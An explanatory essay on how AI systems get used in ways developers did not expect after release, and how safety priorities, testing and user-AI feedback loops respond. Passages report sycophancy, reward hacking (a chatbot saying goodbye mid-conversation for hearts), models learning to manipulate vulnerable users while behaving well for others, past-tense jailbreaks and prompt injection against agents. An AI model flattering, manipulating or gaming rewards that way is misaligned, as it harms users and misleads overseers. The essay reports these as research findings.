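# Unanticipated uses of AI after release and how developers revise their safety priorities

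## What is an unanticipated use of AI, and why does it matter for safety?

An unanticipated use of an AI system is one whose kind, frequency or seriousness the developer did not expect at release. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged such a use in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post about an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, too eager to please. People had come to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The company promised to give this use a larger place in its safety work.

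Developers aim much of their safety work at particular harms. For example, they expect some users to ask about biological weapons, so they write tests on that subject and train the model to handle those questions. A use that the developer did not expect gets only the protection that happens to carry over from this work, and it can still expose many people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If one in a thousand of them took up an unexpected use, that would be at least 700,000 people a week.

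The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. A use case is a kind of task people use a system for, such as writing code or seeking personal advice, and an intended use is one the developer designed or tested the system for. Misuse is use that breaks the developer's rules or aims to cause harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse a little differently, as uses that violate laws and democratic values, and its examples include phishing and censorship. By either definition, asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage is not misuse. Unanticipated use and misuse therefore overlap only in part, since every developer expects phishing, while questions about a marriage may surprise a developer without breaking any rule.

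A safety priority is a use or risk that the developer gives dedicated testing, training, rules and staff ahead of others. No developer can give all of these to everything, so some uses will always rank low, and the ranking is based on a guess about what people will do.

### Why a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses

A pharmaceutical company tests a drug for particular conditions, and a regulator approves it for those conditions. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other purposes, but they can check whether a prescription departs from the approved uses. A braking system's intended use is even easier to define, because a brake does one thing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on this kind of certainty about use. They design a system to a precise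 specification, search systematically for hazards, and then argue that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The argument largely holds until someone changes the design.

Developers train large AI models on enormous collections of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. One such system can summarise a contract, find a fault in a program and draft a personal letter, without developers having to build each ability separately.

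A new use also requires no engineering. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, compares general-purpose models with older, narrow tools such as predictive policing software. The makers of a narrow tool had to decide what task it would perform, where its data came from and how to measure its behaviour before they could build it, and an inspector could in principle examine those choices. With a general-purpose model, a new application requires only a prompt. The paper concludes that the conditions that once made safety achievable have collapsed, and that better design could not restore them. This seems too strong for a developer that runs a model on its own servers, because the developer can still monitor and restrict what people do. The conclusion fits better for a police force or hospital that uses someone else's model for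 its own purpose.

The range of uses also shifts after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can change what a released system can do, so test results from one configuration may leave questions open about another. The paper also warns that a task may be new to the user, or missing from the developer's stated aims, and still closely resemble material in the training data. Personal advice is probably one example, since the internet contains a vast amount of it. A model can be fluent at a task long before its developer has considered it, but fluency does not show that the model's advice is good.

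### Three kinds of unanticipated use

A use of AI can surprise a developer who never thought of it, expected it to be rare, or knew it was common but thought it harmless.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) contains early examples. In June 2020, the company began letting outside programmers build applications on its language models, starting with GPT-3. Its staff worried most about influence operations, which are organised disinformation campaigns, and designed their rules and detection systems to address them. Over the next two years, they stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and it had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. It gave two examples, roleplay of racist fantasies and spam promoting dubious medical products, but did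 not say whether each was unanticipated or only more common than expected. The roleplay seems more likely to have been unanticipated. Spam is much older than language models, so OpenAI more likely anticipated it but underestimated its volume.

Short text, an ordinary product of GPT-3 from the start, is the best early example of a use that a developer knew about but considered harmless or nearly so. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI feared that GPT-3 would be used to produce them and capped the length of its output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw attention to it, could be the greater risk.

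Personal advice does not fit neatly into any one of these descriptions. OpenAI had thought of it, since by May 2025 the company was already testing answers to questions about suicide and health and had researchers working on emotional reliance, a harmful dependence on an AI system for emotional support. OpenAI said it had seen less of this use a year earlier, which suggests that it misjudged how common the use would be. It may also have underestimated the harm that bad advice can do to people who are not in a crisis, though its statement is too brief to be sure.

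The distinction matters in practice because developers need different evidence to find different mistakes. A developer can count what people do with a system to discover a use that it never thought of, or one that has become more common than it expected. Counting will not reveal harm in a use that the developer already knows to be common. For that, someone has to find out what happens to the people who use the system. Some unanticipated uses are welcome. OpenAI also learned that GPT-3 had made previously infeasible applications possible, such as drawing together large amounts of written feedback.

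### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. They then post-train it to turn it into something people can use. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Developers have to choose these signals and their relative weights, so assumptions about what people will ask enter the model well before any safety test.

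Next the developer evaluates the candidate model. OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced employees talk to it. Separate safety evaluations check whether it meets the company's minimum standard. Some of these are launch-blocking, meaning a failure stops the release, while others only track progress between models. In May 2025 the blocking evaluations focused on direct harm by a malicious user. Tests for deception and for hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, mostly tracked progress, although OpenAI promised in the same post to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. For its most advanced models the company also tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and conducts red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It reports the safety testing of major releases in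 a document called a system card.

If the candidate passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the system. It then releases the candidate to everyone and monitors it. According to OpenAI's statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company looks for misuse and emerging risks with classifiers (programs that sort text by its content), fixed rules, and manual and automated review. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described a separate stage of internal deployment, in which the company tests a model's alignment and monitors it closely before external deployment.

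These tests work best when someone can name the harm in advance. A team that worries about biological weapons can write questions about them, hire biologists and set a threshold. The tests do much less for uses that nobody has listed, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that the diversity of use cases makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a model might fail. The first edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already noted that people use these systems for many tasks, often unanticipated ones. Even a harm on the list can be missed if it takes an unfamiliar form. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

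Good test scores can also hide a problem that depends on how a model talks to people. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. This matters for personal advice, where people may well value warmth. Users may like being told they are right, so an A/B test, which measures what users like, might also have missed the problem.

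OpenAI has since developed a test that comes closer to ordinary use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces the older model's response with one from the new model, and searches the results for undesired behaviour. Across several releases, the test's forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or a little under 7. This improves on hand-written questions because the sample includes whatever people already ask, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it.

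The method has limits that matter for unanticipated uses. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The conversations come from users of the previous model, and people may ask different things of a more capable model or one with new tools. OpenAI found that using very recent conversations reduces this error, but even those don't include the requests that the new release will prompt. The method also regenerates only one response at a time, so it would probably miss a harm that builds up over months of conversation.

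### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". People know little about a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow.

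A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model quickly, even after release. OpenAI's full withdrawal of the faulty update in April 2025 took about a day. The things that become hard to change are mostly outside the software. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes the difficulty of late change partly to financial cost and partly to users, who grow accustomed to a technology and build social practices around it. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a year may not welcome a more reserved one. Businesses also come to depend on particular models, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after release disrupt those businesses' operations. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies.

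Governments face the same dilemma, but their policy tools are slower. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

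Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn about a technology, and the other is to predict early which futures the technology might bring about. Collingridge leaned towards flexibility. He favoured trial and error, in which people introduce a technology in small increments, keep its design easy to alter and try to make their mistakes while the consequences are still small.

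Iterative deployment applies a similar idea to AI. The developer releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI has adopted this as a principle and says that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. It had at first declined to release GPT-2, a language model, for fear of malicious applications, but it started GPT-3 as a private beta, a trial with a limited group of users. OpenAI reviewed proposed use cases, limited how much text customers could generate, and tested riskier applications, such as producing long texts, with a few customers at a time. It dropped the waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

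## How do AI systems and the people who use them change each other?

Iterative deployment lets a developer learn from how people use each release, but each release also changes those users. Someone who gets a useful answer about a contract may come back with a question about their marriage. Co-evolution is the process in which people change their behavior in response to AI systems and developers then adjust the systems to that behavior.

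When a developer releases a model, some people begin to do things with it that they did not do before. Their conversations and ratings differ from the data the developer had when it built the model. The developer uses the new data to retrain the model or to decide what to improve. People change their behaviour again in response to the new model, and the cycle repeats.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe how people and AI systems change each other, mainly through recommender systems, which suggest things such as videos, products and driving routes. In 2017, for example, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps chose routes by travel time, but travel times depended on where the apps had already sent people. Pedreschi and colleagues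 accept that people and technology have always changed each other, but argue that AI makes the process faster and more persuasive, partly because companies can record every choice and retrain their systems with little human oversight.

Scholars disagreed about whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology long before chatbots. Technological determinists hold that a new technology changes society irreversibly, as the car changed the layout of American cities. The social shaping view, which emerged in the 1980s, holds that economics, politics and culture affect the choices people make throughout a technology's design. The historian Thomas P. Hughes combined the two in his theory of technological momentum, in which society shapes a young technology and is increasingly shaped by it as it matures, much as in the Collingridge dilemma. The idea that AI systems and their users co-evolve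 is closest to Hughes's view, although a developer can change a chatbot in response to its users, and see them respond in turn, several times a year, while the large technical systems Hughes studied took much longer to change.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when someone keeps retraining a model on data that the model has altered. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such a prediction performative because it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

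Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), where θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. In each round, the developer collects data from people using the current model, θ(t), and chooses the next one as follows:

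θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z drawn from D(θ(t))

A model is stable if this procedure returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the developer moves the parameters by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that distance.
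- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ (gamma) is the strong convexity of the loss, which is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data point firmly to one best model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. If two developers start with different models and face the same public, each round of retraining leaves the gap between their models at most εβ/γ times as large as before. When that factor is below 1, the gap keeps shrinking and both developers converge to the same model. If ε ≥ γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

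The simplest case has one parameter. Suppose a developer forecasts how many personal questions the average user will ask in a week, and prepares the model for that number. Users would ask μ (mu) questions if the developer prepared for none. Each question it prepares for attracts another ε questions, because the answers are better. If the developer measures its error by squaring it, the best new forecast is simply the average of what users did last time:

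θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The table shows what happens when μ = 1 and the developer starts with a forecast of zero.

| Round | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

At ε = 0.5, the forecast settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 2. Half of the final demand exists only because the developer prepared for it, but the developer could not tell this from the last round of data, which would show only that people ask two questions a week. At ε = 1.2, the forecast grows without bound. Real users have limited time, so their questions would eventually level off, but at a number that has little to do with how many they first wanted to ask.

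Retraining can settle on a stable model even when another model would predict better. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that becomes more biased as the model's prediction becomes more confident. If θ is the model's confidence, retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are about 0.14 and 0.25. The more confident model does better because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A company that minimised its prediction error in this way could gain by making its users more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

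The theorem does not carry over directly to chatbots, because large neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge if any one of the three conditions fails. Sudden changes in behaviour can also prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a case of this kind to show how quickly retraining can become unstable. A use that quickly becomes popular once a chatbot is just good enough for it might produce a similar jump.

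The theory also leaves out habit. It assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, so in the theory a person who has confided in a chatbot for a year behaves just like a first-time user.

The most important omission for unanticipated uses is any change in the loss function, the measure of success used in training. A new use changes the task as well as the data. Good advice about a divorce is judged differently from good help with code, and a developer that keeps its old measure of success may never notice the difference. It could retrain on thousands of conversations about divorce, reward the answers that people liked, and converge on a stable model that gives bad advice.

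### How AI changes what people do

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of changing personal use. It covers how often people treat a chatbot as an oracle by asking it for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. Asking whether a manager was unfair counts as oracle use, but asking what might make criticism fair or unfair does not, because the person still makes the judgement.

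Cheng and colleagues divided personal requests into four oracle roles and four matching non-oracle roles, and used a language model to label messages. Its labels matched those of two human annotators 72% and 74% of the time. They applied this method to about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from a smaller dataset collected in 2026. They also recruited 52 Americans who let a tool label their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which added 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

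Among the donors' personal questions, the odds that a message used the chatbot as an oracle rose by 40% a year. The comparison was within each person, so new donors joining the data cannot explain the rise. The donors doubled their total messages each year, and oracle requests per person grew slightly faster, by a factor of 2.27. Oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked chatbots less often to write their personal messages for them. When Cheng and colleagues left out writing, the oracle share of all messages also rose.

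The public WildChat data show less change. The overall share of oracle requests did not rise significantly, although among personal questions, requests for interpretations and verdicts became more common and requests for a set of options became less common. The donors are also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified by having more than 50 past conversations and regularly using a chatbot for personal matters, and only 52 finished. The study is good evidence that some heavy users came to ask for more verdicts, but weak evidence about the public.

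Because a trend alone does not show that the models caused the change, Cheng and colleagues turned to an earlier three-week trial that had randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. The chatbot's behaviour therefore affected what people asked, by about one message in a hundred. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, since the challenging chatbot had the same effect. The gap also did not widen over the three weeks, though it might have if people were forming a habit.

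Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 and found that individuals mostly kept their old habits, even as overall use of the service changed. Across the whole service, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Newcomers, who used the system differently from earlier adopters, accounted for most of this change.

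These results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and colleagues. Six months is short compared with nearly four years, and Hicke and Tomlinson used broad categories that would not separate a request for options from a request for a decision. But the results suggest that a release may change how people use a system mainly by attracting different people. If so, a developer that studied only its long-standing users would miss much of the change. The same caution applies to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026), which compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that left the system to infer what the user wanted shifted by 14.9 percentage points. Experienced users may have learned that they could write less, or new users may have written that way from the start.

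*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which 50 people judged whether arrays of 12 faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged arrays and saw the network's answer only after giving their own, so they could not simply have copied it. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

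When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants, the bias did not grow. One reason was that people deferred less to another person than to the AI, changing their answer in 11% of disagreements with a human and 33% of disagreements with the AI. Another was that the network exaggerated the bias in its training data, especially when the data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with a tilt of 3 percentage points towards "more sad", it classified every array as more sad. User ratings of chatbots are also noisy, so a slight preference for flattery might grow in a similar way, although a chatbot is very different from a small image classifier.

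The influence can also be good. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a group of dots was moving to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

### How people change AI

The most direct way for developers to learn from users is to train a model on their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Meta, whose chatbot let people put a heart on a message they loved. About one message in a thousand received a heart.

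Han and colleagues compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for a chatbot. They preferred hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to produce responses that scored well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

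They then tested the three versions on real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the highest one. Hearts were rare to begin with, so even the 28% increase was only from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In offline tests, helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the most heavily trained one.

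The heavily trained version also began to say goodbye too much, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, because people often put a heart on a friendly goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure without doing what the developer wanted. The problem was easy to spot because unnecessary goodbyes look silly, but bad advice that people enjoy would be much harder to notice.

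Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer that looked at average behaviour would probably see nothing wrong.

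Evidence from real conversations is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that they received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a person's value judgements or actions had been distorted, but still above average when the person had adopted a false belief. This is probably because someone with a false belief usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, whereas someone who regrets sending a message does. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

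### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

Most of these studies cover one part of the loop. Glickman and Sharot covered nearly all of it, but they did not retrain their network on the answers of the people it had influenced. Cheng and colleagues describe a full loop, but only as a hypothesis. In their account, answers that give verdicts lead people to ask for more verdicts, people rate such answers highly, and the ratings go into training.

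The word "delve" may be the best example of influence passing from people to AI and back. Early versions of ChatGPT used it far more than people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, traces this kind of overuse to training on human feedback, rather than to the model's architecture or the text it first learned from. People then picked up the word. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, later extended to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. It estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release.

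People then began to avoid the word as it became known as a sign of AI writing, and by the end of the data its use in these podcasts was 15% below the estimate. OpenAI's later models also dropped it. Yakura and colleagues interpret this as the company reacting to its users, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the models' word choices.

Not every study finds the same effect. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also looked at unscripted speech and found a moderate rise in some words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, but no significant rise in "delve". It warned that AI might only be amplifying changes already under way. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which answers this concern well. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud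 without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary.

Word choice is easy to study because anyone can count words in public recordings. The effects of personal advice are harder to study because the conversations are private and researchers outside the companies cannot see what goes into retraining. Pedreschi and colleagues say that a proper study would need to record, in every cycle, what the system recommended, how people responded, and how the company then retrained the system. Without such records, researchers have to make assumptions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), for example, used WildChat to look for signs that successive versions of GPT were narrowing people's ideas, and assumed that WildChat resembled the use of GPT at large. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot casts doubt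 on that assumption, since they found that WildChat contains far too many expert users and automated requests to be representative.

### Does "co-evolution" explain anything, or does it spread the blame?

OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 post on sycophancy that "AI and society have co-evolved". In biology, co-evolution happens when two species adapt to each other without anyone directing the process. A company that uses the term can make its own decisions sound like events outside its control.

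Co-evolution explains some things that a one-way account would miss. People noticed the spread of "delve" and pushed back, whereas the word should have kept spreading or levelled off if people simply reacted to technology. The worked example shows why the demand developers measure might not have existed without them, so they may be doing more than responding to it. To add more than the observation that both sides changed, an account of co-evolution has to identify which signal the developer collected, how it changed the model, and what people did next.

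Users and developers are not equally responsible for a feedback loop, even a well-documented one. Han and colleagues write that users, not researchers, define the reward in their method, but users did so only by deciding which messages to give a heart. A person who put a heart on a friendly goodbye was not asking for a chatbot that ends conversations early. Meta's staff put the heart button in the product, chose hearts over other signals, turned them into a reward and set its weight.

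Developers also have far more reach than any one user. Yakura and colleagues compare the relationship to a hub with many spokes, in which a few companies each reach millions of people. A developer can change the chatbot for every user by changing a reward, which no single user can do by changing their habits. Pedreschi and colleagues make a similar point when they adapt Marx's question about the means of production to ask who owns the "means of recommendation".

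In one simulation, a program sent police to the districts where it predicted the most crime. The police found more crime there because they were there to see it, and their reports went back into the program. The program's estimates of crime drifted away from the historical record. Residents had no way to break this feedback loop, but the researchers largely fixed it with a small change to how the program used the new reports.

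The best argument for sharing responsibility is that users make their own choices. OpenAI didn't tell people to ask ChatGPT about their marriages, and a developer that refused to answer would be overriding what many adults want. But what people say they want depends on how the developer asks. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people compared an answer that gave a verdict with one that helped the user think. They chose the second 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Of the 52 people who donated their histories, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

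A thumbs-up button records only the first of these two kinds of preference, and users cannot decide which kind goes into training. "Co-evolved" fairly describes how people brought their personal problems to ChatGPT on their own initiative, but OpenAI chose to use thumbs-up ratings as a reward when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

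## How do unplanned uses arise, and could developers have foreseen them?

People found their own uses for products long before they began asking ChatGPT for help with personal problems. Medicine has unusually good records of off-label use, in which doctors prescribe drugs for purposes that a regulator has not approved.

Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel (2006) studied who discovers new uses for drugs already on the market. They took 29 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, searched the next five years of medical literature for new applications, and found 143, or about five per drug. They then traced the first report of each and asked its authors whether they had made the discovery themselves. Practising clinicians, working independently of drug companies and university researchers, had made 82 of the discoveries, or 57%.

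Doctors treating patients found more than half of the new uses, even though the drug companies had studied these products for years and stood to profit from them. The count leaves out any doctor who tried a drug on a few patients and published nothing.

Doctors start prescribing drugs off-label quickly, often before there is evidence to support the use. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites an estimate that off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a new drug's approval. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) cites an overall share of 21%, and adds that only 27% of those prescriptions are supported by evidence of safety and efficacy. A doctor can at least examine the patient afterwards, whereas nobody follows up with a person who takes a chatbot's advice about a marriage.

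### How unplanned uses of AI begin

Unplanned uses often arise when someone tries something and finds that it works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Code in February 2025 as a tool for programmers. It is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by reading files, running commands and using other programs. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026) that it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they did so before using it "for almost everything else". *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants.

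Anthropic did not have to add anything to make this possible, because programs and spreadsheets are both files on a computer, and an agent that can edit one can edit the other. *Claude Cowork* (Fabisevich, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who called Claude Code "with hindsight, poorly named" because it can automate anything a person can do by typing commands.

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of the tool for people who don't program. The technology was much the same, but the users were at greater risk. The agent can delete files if it misunderstands an instruction, and while programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, someone sorting family photos may have only one copy. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic ran Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that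 limits what the agent can reach. After a user accidentally removed files, it added protection against deletion. Anthropic also said that it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for, and encouraged them to try things they did not expect to work.

OpenAI's Codex, an agent first released in April 2025, followed a similar path. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI originally designed it for software development, where people can check the output fairly easily. By June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20% of users were knowledge workers, who made things such as contracts, spreadsheets and presentations with it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex had risen 137-fold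 since August 2025 among individual customers and 189-fold among customers in organisations. These increases are so large partly because hardly any non-developers used Codex at first. The increase was 12-fold among OpenAI's own staff, where more non-developers already used it.

Johnston and colleagues classified users by their most common type of request in the previous 30 days. A programmer who mostly used Codex to write code and once asked it to do a tax return would count as a developer, so these figures undercount repurposing. People also used Codex for work outside their own expertise. More than a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which some of them may not have been able to check.

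The tasks also got bigger. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The time estimates are rough because a language model made them from a small sample of users, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

Some of this growth was planned. OpenAI updated the Codex app for general office work, and the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said in an interview published in March that the company planned to offer it to non-technical workers (Fortune, 2026). He acknowledged that much work remained on security. A developer that notices a new use can start selling its product for that use within months, possibly before making the use safe.

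When a company lets outsiders build products on its model, the people who use those products also find uses for the model. In December 2019, a Utah startup called Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their character does and an OpenAI model writes what happens next. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reports that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model, GPT-3, in the summer of 2020 and promoted the game in its marketing. A new monitoring system then revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. In April 2021, Latitude began testing a filter but did not tell its players, according to Utah Business.

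Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) dates the game's content problems to the arrival of GPT-3. This may be right, but the monitoring was also new, so earlier problems could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI knew about the game and had approved it, but players could type anything they liked, so OpenAI had little information about how they would use it.

New features can change how people use AI even when the underlying model stays much the same. A text-only chatbot can explain how to reorganise a calendar, but an agent that controls the computer can do it. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates this change to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary people began to let agents manage their calendars, control their web browsers, and read and write their files.

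Voice is another example. *Mirages* (2023), a paper on how people come to see chatbots as human, noted that a voice alone can make a system seem like a person. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a lifelike voice the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes early testers who spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." The company also warned that a system that remembers details about its users could make them dependent on it.

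Price and availability matter too. Therapists are expensive and often have waiting lists, while a chatbot is free or nearly free and answers at any hour. In a footnote to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that people might form social relationships with the model out of preference or for "lack of optionality", meaning they had nobody else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the risks of attachment become more important when people have no source of human support.

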